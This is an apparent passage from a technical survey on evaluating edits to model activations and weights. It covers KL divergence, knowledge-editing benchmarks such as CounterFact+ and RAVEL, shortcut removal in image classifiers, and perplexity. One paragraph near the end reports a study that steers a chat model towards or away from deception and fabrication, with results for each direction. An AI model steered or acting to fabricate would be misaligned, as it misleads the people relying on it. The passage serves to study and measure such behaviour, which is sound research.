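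The probe readings for the target concept corresponded to BERT's behaviour. Without edits, BERT chose the right verb 98.62% of the time. After AlterRep switched the subject's number in the final layer, BERT got nearly every verb wrong at most edit strengths, as we would expect if it used the number that the probe was reading. Edits with higher completeness generally had larger effects on the verb. Canby and colleagues made this comparison only in the final layer, where the only remaining step is turning activations into words.

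There is no matching evidence for the non-target concept. The noun before the blank should have no influence on the verb, and BERT's high accuracy suggests that it has little. When FGSM lowers selectivity to 0.40, it disturbs information that hardly affects this task but could matter in a task that depends on that noun. An evaluator can edit the non-target concept deliberately to test whether the output changes. If it does, a shift in that concept's reading is a real warning. The shift may still matter for other inputs even if the output stays the same, so the test has to cover the kinds of inputs that the edited model will receive in use.

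## Does the edit change outputs it should leave alone?

Evaluators can run the edited and unedited models on inputs that the edit should not affect. Any difference between their outputs is a side effect, whichever concept caused it, whereas a probe can only check a concept it was trained to read. The result depends on how evaluators compare the outputs and even more on which inputs they choose. A different choice of inputs can change which editing method looks best.

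### Comparing output probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The usual measure of output divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the unedited model's distribution for an input and $Q$ is the edited model's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $w$. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat.

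Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and an edit moves their probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The divergence is

$$0.7 \ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 = 0.085 \text{ nats}$$

The first token is still the most likely, so a test that records only the model's top answer would show no change in accuracy. But a chatbot that samples its words from these probabilities would now choose that token 50% of the time instead of 70%.

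An edit can also change the top answer while causing little divergence. For example, moving two probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) gives a divergence of only 0.0008 nats. Divergence and accuracy therefore can't replace each other. Divergence also doesn't distinguish harm from improvement, because correcting a mistake raises it too.

The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the first example changes the result only slightly, to 0.092 nats, but the gap grows when an edit makes a rare token common. If the unedited model gives the right word a probability of 0.999 and a nonsense word 0.001, and the edited model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.69 nats with the unedited model first and 2.76 with the edited model first. Papers on editing usually put the unedited model first, which penalizes this kind of error less.

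Matching edits on divergence also makes comparisons between them fairer, because a stronger edit tends to have larger effects of every kind. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares steering directions at strengths that produce the same average divergence on neutral Wikipedia sentences. In three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that steered best at equal divergence. Sadeghi and Becker caution that equal divergence on neutral text does not guarantee equal disruption on real tasks.

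### What an average can hide

The divergence over a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, with the earlier tokens drawn from the first model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, gives this standard result. At 0.085 nats per token, the divergence over a 100-token answer would be 8.5 nats.

Most papers report an average over tokens, but very different edits can have the same average. An edit that shifts one token in 100 by 4 nats averages 0.04 nats per token, and so does an edit that shifts every token by 0.04. The first might remove a "not", while the second might only vary the wording a little. The position of the change also matters, because the opening of an answer affects what the model writes next. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), the divergence between steered and unsteered chat models was largest in the first few tokens and then quickly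 settled.

Averaging over prompts can hide serious damage, just as averaging over concepts can, so evaluators should also report results for the worst prompts, or the share of prompts where the damage exceeds some threshold. Where they measure in the text also matters. Sadeghi and Becker compare the predictions for a single token after each neutral sentence, so their figure excludes any damage that builds up over a long answer.

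### Choosing inputs that should stay the same

The simplest test inputs are random text. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) call an edit local if the average KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the edit is small on randomly sampled inputs. Their method edits a model's weights rather than its activations. If an edit updates the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", an unrelated input might be "What team does Messi play for?" Random inputs are easy to collect and resemble ordinary use, but most are so unrelated to the edit that even an imprecise edit may not change the model's outputs on them.

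A harder test uses near neighbours, which are inputs that resemble the target but whose answers should not change. If an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in New York, a near neighbour might be a question about where the Louvre is. Evaluators can also ask about other properties of the edited thing, such as the tower's colour. These questions are harder still, because the edit changes activations that the answers may depend on.

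Another option is to use inputs that lack the concept. An edit that removes neckties should not change a photograph without one. This test suits edits that run on every input, but an edit that runs only when a condition holds can pass because it never runs on these inputs.

### CounterFact+ and the effect of a harder test

CounterFact, a dataset from research on knowledge editing, contains 21,919 false statements for testing edits to a model's weights. One edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. Its neighbouring prompts are about other native speakers of French, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The score is the share of these prompts for which the edited model still gives "French" a higher probability than "English".

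Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, suspected that this test was too easy. After an edit to GPT-2-medium that moved the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre first could make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Their benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore puts the edited statement before each neighbouring prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

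The tests covered three ways of editing GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. FT-L fine-tunes one layer while limiting how much each weight can change. ROME calculates and applies a small change to one layer's weights, and MEMIT spreads such a change over several layers.

| Model | Score on CounterFact | Score on CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 |
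| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The edited models scored about 80% on the original test but 33% to 54% on the harder one. The unedited model's score also fell, by 20 points, so the edits can't have caused the whole drop. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that the model may be more likely to output words that appeared recently in its input.

A fairer measure is the gap between the edited and unedited models on the same prompts. Between the original test and the harder one, this gap grew from 4 points to 30 for ROME and from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, but only from 4 to 9 for FT-L. MEMIT therefore looked best on the original test and FT-L on the harder one, although the edits were the same.

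The KL divergence also rose on the harder prompts, about fivefold for ROME and by about 60% for FT-L. But the published values are too small to be sums in nats. For ROME on CounterFact+, the published average is 0.000018. On the same prompts, ROME changed the average gap between the probabilities of the true and edited answers by about 0.23, which requires an average divergence of at least 0.02 nats. Perhaps the calculation averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing over them. If so, the ratios between methods are still informative, but the values are not comparable with those from other papers.

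*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested edits to GPT-J on 1,683 facts. It found the same weakness, and a worse one on questions about other properties of the edited subject. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York might answer "New York" when asked for the tower's colour. After ROME edits, the model favoured the true answer on 79% of ordinary neighbouring prompts (82% before editing), on 30% when the edited statement came first (62% before), and on 12% of the questions about other properties (80% before). The unedited model did almost as well on those questions as on the neighbouring prompts, so difficult prompts can't explain the drop to 12%.

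Wang and colleagues trace much of this to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. After an edit, some parts of this mechanism give too much weight to the edited subject. Penalising this shift during editing more than doubled some scores on the two harder tests, while edit success fell by only 0.19%.

Both papers test weight edits, so their scores don't carry over directly to activation edits. The methods are related, though, because ROME first looks for an output of one layer, at the subject's last token, that would make the model state the new fact. It then changes the weights so that the layer produces that output. An activation edit at the same token could spread through later attention in a similar way, so a test of such an edit should include prompts that mention the edited subject before asking about something else.

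### RAVEL: changing one attribute of an entity

*RAVEL* applies this kind of test to edits of activations. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. An edit should change one attribute and leave the others alone.

The new activations come from a second entity, such as Tokyo if we want to make the model place Paris in Asia. We run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the part of its activations that supposedly holds the continent. We then run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the same part of the activations at the last token of "Paris" with the recorded values. The model should now answer "Asia". If we make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". Using values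 that the network itself produces reduces the problem of unnatural activations, although the values for Tokyo's continent may never normally occur alongside the rest of the activations for Paris.

The cause score is the share of prompts about the edited attribute for which the model gives the second entity's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute for which the original answer survives, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is their average:

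$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

The 2024 experiments used the language model Llama2-7B and mostly facts that it already output correctly. Some methods learned without labels which activations to replace. Among them were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main axes of variation, and an SAE, but both still needed a probe to pick the relevant components. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains a set of directions so that replacing the activations along them gives the desired answer. Multi-task DAS (MDAS) also trains them so that the replacement leaves the other attributes unchanged. These are the results in percent for cities that were not used to train the methods. The last column, which isn't part of the benchmark, shows the harmonic mean of the cause and isolation scores. Canby and colleagues combine their two scores the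 same way.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| SAE | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 36.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| MDAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 69.8 |

An ordinary average overrates weak edits. Doing nothing would score about 0 on cause and near 100 on isolation, for an average of nearly 50. The SAE's average of 52.8 is therefore hardly better than no edit, and its harmonic mean is lower than PCA's. DAS changed the target most often, but it also changed almost half of the answers it should have left alone. Adding isolation to the training goal preserved most of those answers but lowered the cause score by 16 points. MDAS came first, which is not surprising because it is trained for what the benchmark measures, but it did so on cities outside its training set.

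Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Country and language affected each other under all five methods that trained on labelled examples, and so did latitude and longitude. Using DAS to replace the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

However, some of the changes the benchmark penalises are correct consequences of the edit. If Paris were in Asia, its time zone should change, but *RAVEL* counts this as a failure of isolation. Similarly, when an edit changes a city's country, *RAVEL* requires its continent to stay the same, even if the new country is on a different continent.

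Researchers have continued to use the benchmark, often to compare SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues adapted it by training a mask that selects which latents to copy from one city to another. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a cause score of 0.6 for a new type of SAE, roughly double that of other SAEs with similar sparsity, but this score measures efficacy and not side effects. In *C²R* (2026), a training penalty meant to give SAEs cleaner latents left their *RAVEL* performance about the same.

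DAS remains hard to beat. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for locating variables such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. DAS did best, while SAE latents did no better than the network's individual neurons. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, November 2026) introduced a method that replaces the labelled pairs DAS needs with a list of possible answers and a rule for how an edit should change them. With equal data and training, it performed about as well as DAS on multiple-choice questions. On *RAVEL*, it trailed DAS for every model and attribute measured. Muratore and Mathis attribute this to their training targets, which come from the model's own probabilities and are too spread out over the possible answers in this task.

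### Testing an edit on a third concept

In April 2026, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested edits to hierarchies such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), learns a linear map from a model's activations for a child ("Tokyo") to its activations for the parent ("Japan"). Running the map backwards gives a concept direction for "part of Japan". To move a city from one country to another, the edit subtracts the old country's direction and adds the new one's at every layer:

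$$h' = h + \beta \lVert h \rVert\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector at the last token of the city's name, $\lVert h \rVert$ is its length and $\beta$ is the edit strength. Causality, which measures efficacy, is the share of edits after which the new parent is more probable than the old one.

Their locality test applies each edit to an input that belongs to neither concept. For example, an edit from France to Germany might be tested on Osaka, which the model should still place in Japan. The test inputs are all at the same level of the same hierarchy, and the unedited model must answer each one correctly. They measure the side effect as the share of these inputs that the model gets wrong after the edit.

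Sakata and colleagues compared LHE with two simpler ways of finding directions. One trains a linear classifier called a support vector machine (SVM), and the other averages the activations of each parent's children. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Causality | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| LHE | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SVM | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Averaging | 0.16 | 0.06 |

LHE is clearly better than the SVM, with 0.21 more causality for 0.02 more side effect. It is harder to compare LHE with averaging, which has the smallest side effect but rarely works. For both methods, the side effect is about 38% of the causality. A weaker LHE edit might match averaging's side effect of 0.06 and still succeed more often, but we can't tell from results at one strength per method. Sakata and colleagues chose LHE's strength and other settings based on causality and how accurately parents could be read from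 the activations. They did not consider side effects in this choice. The test also counts only wrong answers, so it would miss a shift like the one from 0.7 to 0.5 in the example above. Measuring KL divergence on the same inputs would detect such a shift.

Replacing each LHE edit with one of the same size in a random direction reduced causality from 0.56 to 0.0014, so efficacy depends on the edit's direction, not just its size. Sakata and colleagues did not measure the side effects of the random edits, so it is unknown how much of the 0.21 comes simply from disturbing the activations.

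A separate experiment in the same paper accounts for related facts that should change with an edit. It edits a city's country and then tests the model on the city's region and continent. If the edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and Asia. If the edit moves Tokyo to France, the answers should change to Western Europe and Europe. The paper scores answers that should change separately from those that should stay the same. In one successful edit, moving Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also made Northern Africa more probable than Western Asia, and Africa more probable than Asia.

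In the locations subject area, averaging preserved 86% to 87% of the answers that should have stayed the same in Llama 3.1 8B, slightly more than LHE's 85%. But it made only 12% to 35% of the required changes, depending on the case, compared with 30% to 63% for LHE. Across all five subject areas, LHE failed to make 2,635 of the 4,035 required changes in this model, and in 86% of those failures the edit left the model's top choice unchanged. To avoid giving credit to edits that do little, evaluators could also report preservation for successful edits alone.

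## Does an edited image classifier keep its accuracy?

An image classifier gives each image a label, so the simplest way to check an edit is to count how many labels are still right. Researchers often run this check on edits that remove a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but has no real connection to it. Suppose many blond people in the training photographs appear next to a printed timestamp, and hardly anyone else does. The classifier may learn to treat the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. An edit that removes the timestamp concept should stop this without changing how the classifier judges hair.

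### Clean and attacked test sets

The standard design uses two test sets. In the attacked set, every image carries the shortcut, whatever its true label. A classifier that uses timestamps as a shortcut for blond hair will call many dark-haired people in this set blond, so a rise in accuracy after the edit shows that the edit worked. In the clean set, no image carries the shortcut, so the edit has nothing to remove and a fall in accuracy is collateral damage.

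Neither clean accuracy nor attacked accuracy means much alone. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of clean images and 60% of attacked ones. One edit changes these scores to 94% and 92%, while a different edit to the original classifier changes them to 75% and 74%. Both edits raise attacked accuracy and nearly close the gap between the two sets, so both have largely removed the shortcut. But the second edit has also made the classifier worse at its task, which shows only in the drop in clean accuracy from 95% to 75%.

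### A projection that assumes right angles

Several vision studies use an edit called P-ClArC (Projective Class Artifact Compensation). It works like the simple projection, except that it moves the reading along the shortcut's direction to the average for clean images instead of to zero:

$$z' = z - \big(v \cdot (z - \bar{z})\big)\,v$$

Here $z$ is the image's activations, $v$ is the shortcut's concept direction, scaled to length one, and $\bar{z}$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. For example, if the shortcut is a timestamp and images without one have an average reading of 1 along $v$, the edit lowers the reading of a timestamped image from 6 to 1.

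The method assumes that all other concepts are at right angles to $v$. Clean images would then all have the same reading along $v$, and the edit would not change them. But if a clean image has a reading of 3 because of another feature, the edit lowers its reading to 1 too and removes part of that feature.

*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a classifier that has learned to recognise horses by the hurdles they jump over. Hurdles are striped, so removing "hurdle" may also weaken "stripes", which the classifier needs to tell zebras from horses. The paper proposes running the edit only when it seems necessary. The edit can run when the classifier predicts a class linked to the shortcut, in this case "horse", so it would not run on an image classified as "zebra". It can also run when a separate detector finds the shortcut in the activations.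 The strictest version requires both conditions.

### What conditional editing preserves

Besides illustrating the idea with a zebra, Bareeva and colleagues tested it on three standard image classifiers, using two datasets. FunnyBirds contains computer-generated images of birds. The researchers put a green box into a third of the training images of one species (A) and labelled those images as another species (B), so the classifiers learned to associate a green box with B. ISIC2019 contains photographs of skin lesions in eight classes, where some reflections, band-aids and pen marks are correlated with particular diagnoses. To create the attacked version of the ISIC2019 test set, the researchers pasted a reflection onto every image.

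The table gives accuracy in percent. "Conditional" is the version that requires both conditions.

| Classifier | Edit | Birds, clean | Birds with box | Lesions, clean | Lesions with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | none | 98.8 | 12.1 | 83.3 | 50.1 |
| ResNet18 | every image | 40.1 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 45.1 |
| ResNet18 | conditional | 97.6 | 97.0 | 83.0 | 50.3 |
| VGG16 | none | 98.8 | 27.3 | 79.5 | 20.1 |
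| VGG16 | every image | 59.9 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 56.8 |
| VGG16 | conditional | 98.8 | 27.3 | 79.2 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | none | 99.4 | 6.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | every image | 91.6 | 3.0 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | conditional | 99.4 | 6.1 | 84.4 | 63.0 |

Editing every image did a lot of damage. The edited ResNet18's perfect score on birds with a box is misleading because all of those birds are really species A. The percentages fit a test set with 33 of these birds and 167 clean images, 67 of which show species A. A classifier that always answered "A" would score 100% on the birds with a box and 40.1% (67 out of 167) on the clean images. VGG16 seems to answer "B" every time, which would give 0% and 59.9%.

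A plausible cause of the ResNet18 collapse is that the network had learned to treat the box as evidence for species B, so the box and the features of B shared a direction. Bareeva and colleagues found that even clean images of B had high readings along the box direction. Removing that direction therefore made the network more likely to classify B birds as A. Something similar may happen with many shortcuts, because a network that uses a shortcut has linked it to a class. In the lesion photographs, pale skin and white patches also gave high readings for "reflection".

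Conditional editing protected clean accuracy in every case, but it often achieved little else. On the birds, it worked well only in ResNet18. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, both scores were exactly those of the unedited classifier. For VGG16, a heatmap method that estimates how much each region contributes to the prediction showed the box's share falling from 22.7% to 11.3%, which would have wrongly suggested that the edit had improved accuracy.

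On the lesion images, conditional editing lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.9 points but raised accuracy on images with reflections by only 0.2 to 7.3 points. Using only the predicted class as the condition often gave a better trade-off. For VGG16, it raised accuracy on images with reflections from 20.1% to 47.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Bareeva and colleagues point out that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger when they should, which weakens the edit.

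Results on a second bird dataset show that a clean test set can miss severe damage when the edit rarely runs on clean images. The dataset has ten species, and ten background objects appear only with one of them. After the conditional edit, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.4% on clean images, but from 97.0% to 1.5% on images with the objects. Some of the original 97.0% probably came from the shortcut, but losing the shortcut wouldn't explain accuracy below the 10% or so expected from random guessing. The edit must have damaged the features that identify the bird, and only on the images where it ran.

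The same dataset shows why an attacked set needs the shortcut on images of every class. The objects appear only with the species they indicate, so an unedited classifier can score well on those images by relying on the objects. ResNet18 classified all of them correctly before any edit, so no edit could improve its accuracy on them.

### Making the directions perpendicular

Conditional editing leaves the overlap between concepts in place and avoids using the edit where it might hurt. The refitting that Erogullari and colleagues used on CelebA aims to remove the overlap instead. Its penalty is

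$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \lVert VV^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2$$

where each row of $V$ is one concept direction of length one and $I$ is the identity matrix. The entries of $VV^{\top}$ are the overlaps between pairs of directions, so the penalty is the sum of the squared overlaps between different concepts, with each pair counted twice. Two directions with an overlap of 0.5 contribute $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and perpendicular directions contribute nothing.

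The full objective adds this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual loss for fitting the directions. Users can also emphasize the pairs of concepts that matter most by multiplying their overlaps by a factor $\beta$ before squaring, so $\beta = 100$ makes those pairs count 10,000 times as much.

To test whether this reduces damage, Erogullari and colleagues trained a VGG16 classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, so that the two artificial concepts would be entangled. They then removed the timestamp with P-ClArC, using either the ordinary direction or the refitted one.

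The unedited classifier did much worse on the attacked set than on the clean set, so it had learned the shortcut. Editing with the ordinary direction improved accuracy on the attacked set only slightly and greatly reduced accuracy on the clean set. After an edit with the refitted direction, the classifier did well on both sets.

The drop more likely comes from overlap between "timestamp" and the features of blond hair, which appeared together in training, than from the box. The box can't directly explain the drop because the clean images contain no boxes. The researchers refitted the directions for 40 CelebA attributes, including blond hair, along with those for the timestamp and the box. The penalty therefore pushed the timestamp direction away from blond hair, the concept the classifier needed. The penalty may work less well when nobody has labelled the features that matter for the task.

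The entanglement with the box showed up in heatmaps instead, where the ordinary timestamp direction responded to both the box and the timestamp, while the refitted one responded mainly to the timestamp. Testing on a clean set without boxes would not reveal any damage to the box concept, so an evaluator who cared about it would need a third test set with boxes but no timestamps.

Making concept directions perpendicular can make them worse at detecting their own concepts. Erogullari and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than an image without it. The average changed little, but in VGG16 the direction for "young" lost the most, the one for "pale skin" gained the most, and the one for "black hair" hardly changed. When the penalty that pushes directions to be perpendicular was weighted too heavily, the average fell sharply because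 the directions became perpendicular without matching their concepts.

Editing is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat when concepts are actually related. For example, grey hair is evidence of age, so a direction for "young" that excludes it uses less of the available evidence. Anyone who plans to edit a particular concept should therefore check the AUROC for that concept as well as the average.

Refitting also can't remove overlap between the two concepts in the network itself. When they overlap there, any perpendicular pair of directions would misdescribe at least one of them. The good result on both test sets suggests that this wasn't a serious problem for timestamps and blond hair, but it comes from one artificial shortcut in one classifier.

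### Harm that the average hides

In the lesion experiment, EfficientNet-B0 had a clean accuracy of 51.5% when P-ClArC ran on every image, but its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 8.5%. If this F1 score is an average over the eight classes, both numbers match a classifier that gives every image the same label. About half of the images in ISIC2019 show ordinary moles, so a classifier that labels every image an ordinary mole would be right about half the time and miss every melanoma.

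Less extreme cases are harder to notice, since an average over classes hides damage just as an average over concepts or prompts does.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) gives enough detail to separate an edit's effects on different classes. The method converts a trained network into one that predicts labels from a weighted sum of concept readings. Users can then set a concept's weight to zero for one class. This changes how the classifier uses the concept rather than the activations, but the same questions about accuracy apply.

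In each of nine scenarios, the classifier chose between five classes, one of which had a shortcut. For instance, every keyboard in the training images came with a cat, and no keyboard in the test images did. Thirty volunteers looked at the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and removed those that seemed irrelevant. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of concepts at random, and also fine-tuned the model on images like those in the test. The test sets had equally many images of each class, so the accuracy on the other four classes follows from the published numbers. These are the averages over the nine scenarios, in percent:

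| Change | Affected class | Other four classes | All five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 84.8 | 80.3 |
| Concepts removed at random | 60.4 | 84.7 | 79.9 |
| Concepts removed by volunteers | 71.9 | 84.8 | 82.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

Random removal and fine-tuning have the same overall accuracy, although random removal slightly lowered accuracy on the affected class, while fine-tuning greatly raised it but lowered accuracy on the other four. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mainly compare results on the affected class alone, where the volunteers' edits achieved about half the gain of fine-tuning. Over all five classes, the volunteers did better than fine-tuning because their edits didn't lower accuracy on the other four.

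Results for individual scenarios varied more. In the keyboard scenario, random removal lowered accuracy on keyboards from 52.0% to 41.2%, but overall accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 72.7%. In a scenario where beds appeared with cats, fine-tuning raised accuracy on beds by 12 points but lowered it on the other classes by 20 points on average.

With more classes, average accuracy is even less sensitive to damage in any one of them. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) changed a classifier's weights so that it would treat one concept as another, such as a snowy road as an ordinary road. In their large-scale tests, they considered only settings that lowered ordinary test accuracy by no more than 0.25%. If this means percentage points, the limit allows 125 extra errors on the 50,000 ImageNet test images. Each class has only 50 test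 images, so an edited classifier could get every image in two classes wrong and still pass. They report that the exact limit made little difference to their results, but those results concern how many errors the edits corrected, not how the remaining harm was distributed.

An edit that makes the classifier ignore snow could harm classes that may depend on it, such as "ski". After the snowy-road edit, accuracy on the 246 test images that contained snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images. This is much better evidence about that harm than a small change in overall accuracy, because most of the 50,000 images have nothing to do with snow. Fine-tuning on the same examples did worse in the large-scale tests. It corrected errors in the class that supplied the examples but typically caused more errors than it fixed in other classes.

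The classes to check aren't always obvious. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a ResNet-18 trained on ten easily distinguished classes, then scaled the final layer's weights to suppress or strengthen a feature. One feature responded to towers, both in churches and in old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, perhaps because the network can also recognise a church by its steeple or stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly. Few people would have predicted these results from the name "tower", and the gain would partly offset the loss in average accuracy.

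The damage also depended on how well the autoencoder separated the classes. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, more features were shared between classes, and strong edits changed accuracy on more of the classes they weren't meant to affect. Editing the activations with the same feature produced a similar pattern, so Flovik attributes the damage to the features rather than to whether weights or activations were edited.

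Even per-class accuracy can be too coarse, because a shortcut often harms only some members of a class. A hair-colour classifier that associates blond hair with women may do well on blond people overall but badly on blond men. Researchers therefore group the test images by both label and shortcut, and report the lowest group accuracy. In the timestamp example, the four groups would be blond and non-blond people, each with and without a timestamp. Worst-group accuracy covers failures on both clean and attacked images.

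Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, measured worst-group and average accuracy for edits that change one weight per class. The edits raised the worst group's accuracy on both CelebA and Waterbirds, though they would look harmful if judged by average accuracy alone. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 84.9%, while average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 90.3%. On Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut for telling water birds from land birds, the worst group's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% and the average fell from 99.7% to 95.1%.

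Strengthening the edit helped only up to a point. On a task with cats and dogs, the classifier was least accurate on dogs before editing. As Hakemi and colleagues increased the edit strength, it became least accurate on cats, and still stronger edits ruined the classifier. An evaluator who tracked only dogs, the group the edit was meant to help, would have missed the harm to cats.

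## Does an edited language model keep its fluency and abilities?

An edited language model can write fluently but get facts wrong, or compute the right answer but fail to state it. Evaluators therefore check fluency and abilities separately.

### Two kinds of perplexity

For a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

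where $P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. The expression inside the exponential is the average loss per token. If an edit raises this loss from 2.0 to 2.3 nats, perplexity rises from 7.4 to 10.0, a factor of $e^{0.3} = 1.35$. The factor depends only on the increase in loss, so it is the better number for comparing models that start from different perplexities.

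Papers use perplexity to measure two different things. Fixed-text perplexity measures how well the edited model predicts human-written text, such as a Wikipedia article. Output perplexity measures how well another model, often the unedited one, predicts text that the edited model generated.

### Predicting a passage that people wrote

Fixed-text perplexity is closely related to output divergence. When the unedited model generates the passage, the expected increase in loss per token equals the average KL divergence between the two models. The 0.085 nats in the three-token example above would then raise perplexity by about 9%. On human-written text, the loss can also fall, because an edit may happen to make the words in the text more likely.

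The passage used to measure perplexity should have little to do with the target concept. A model steered away from insults should have higher perplexity on insulting text, and that increase would be a sign that the edit worked.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, measured fixed-text perplexity on Wikipedia articles while steering Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct towards or away from deception. The edits applied to every token in 14 layers. Another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, rated the steered answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication and coherence. The table shows two edits against fabrication, both with directions from examples in which the model had instructions to deceive or be honest:

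| Where the direction came from | Strength | Fabrication | Coherence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 0 | 6.2 | 100 | 4.81 |
| last token of the prompt | −1 | 1.3 | 100 | 7.28 |
| tokens of the answer | −1 | 2.0 | 100 | 48.17 |

The judge rated the two edits almost equally good, but one raised perplexity by 50% and the other raised it tenfold. Edits of the same strength in random directions raised it by only 6% to 8%, so the damage came from these particular directions and not just from the strength of the edits.

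The judge may have rated some answers too highly. Among answers that it rated below 90 for coherence, its average rating was 50, while a person's was 24. This gap doesn't explain a perfect 100, though, and both measurements could be right. The judge rated short answers to questions, whereas the perplexity test measured how well the model predicted encyclopaedia articles. An edit might leave a chatbot's sentences intact and still disturb how it processes a long document. Someone could reasonably give the tenfold increase in perplexity less weight if they plan to use the model only for short chats, but not if they want it to read reports.

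### Output that another model finds predictable

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) is a good example of how to measure output perplexity. It runs each steered answer through the unsteered model and calculates the average loss, then does the same with the unsteered model's own answer to the same prompt as a baseline. The paper reports loss instead of perplexity, which grows exponentially with loss and is harder to read at high edit strengths. It also reports token counts, which showed that answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 when one method steered for compassion at high strengths. An average per token can't show this change.

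The main weakness of output perplexity is that repetitive text can score very well. Suppose an edited model writes "contentment" 50 times, and the word is a single token. The scoring model might give the first one a probability of 0.001, the second 0.5 and each of the others 0.95, since by then the pattern is obvious. The average loss is then 0.2 nats and the perplexity is 1.2, far lower than for normal prose.

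This happened when Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine small models towards emotions such as happiness and calm. An external language model scored the output at a low edit strength (0.005) and at one ten times higher:

| Steered model | Perplexity, weak edit | Perplexity, strong edit | Jeong's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 29.8 | 5.0 | coherent |
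| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | repetitive |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | incoherent |

A huge increase in perplexity clearly signals a problem, but a decrease is hard to interpret. Perplexity fell more for the model that Jeong calls coherent than for the one that repeated itself. Jeong also suggests that steering may have improved the coherence of a fourth model, whose perplexity fell from 47.5 to 41.4. Slightly more repetitive text could cause the same drop, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement.

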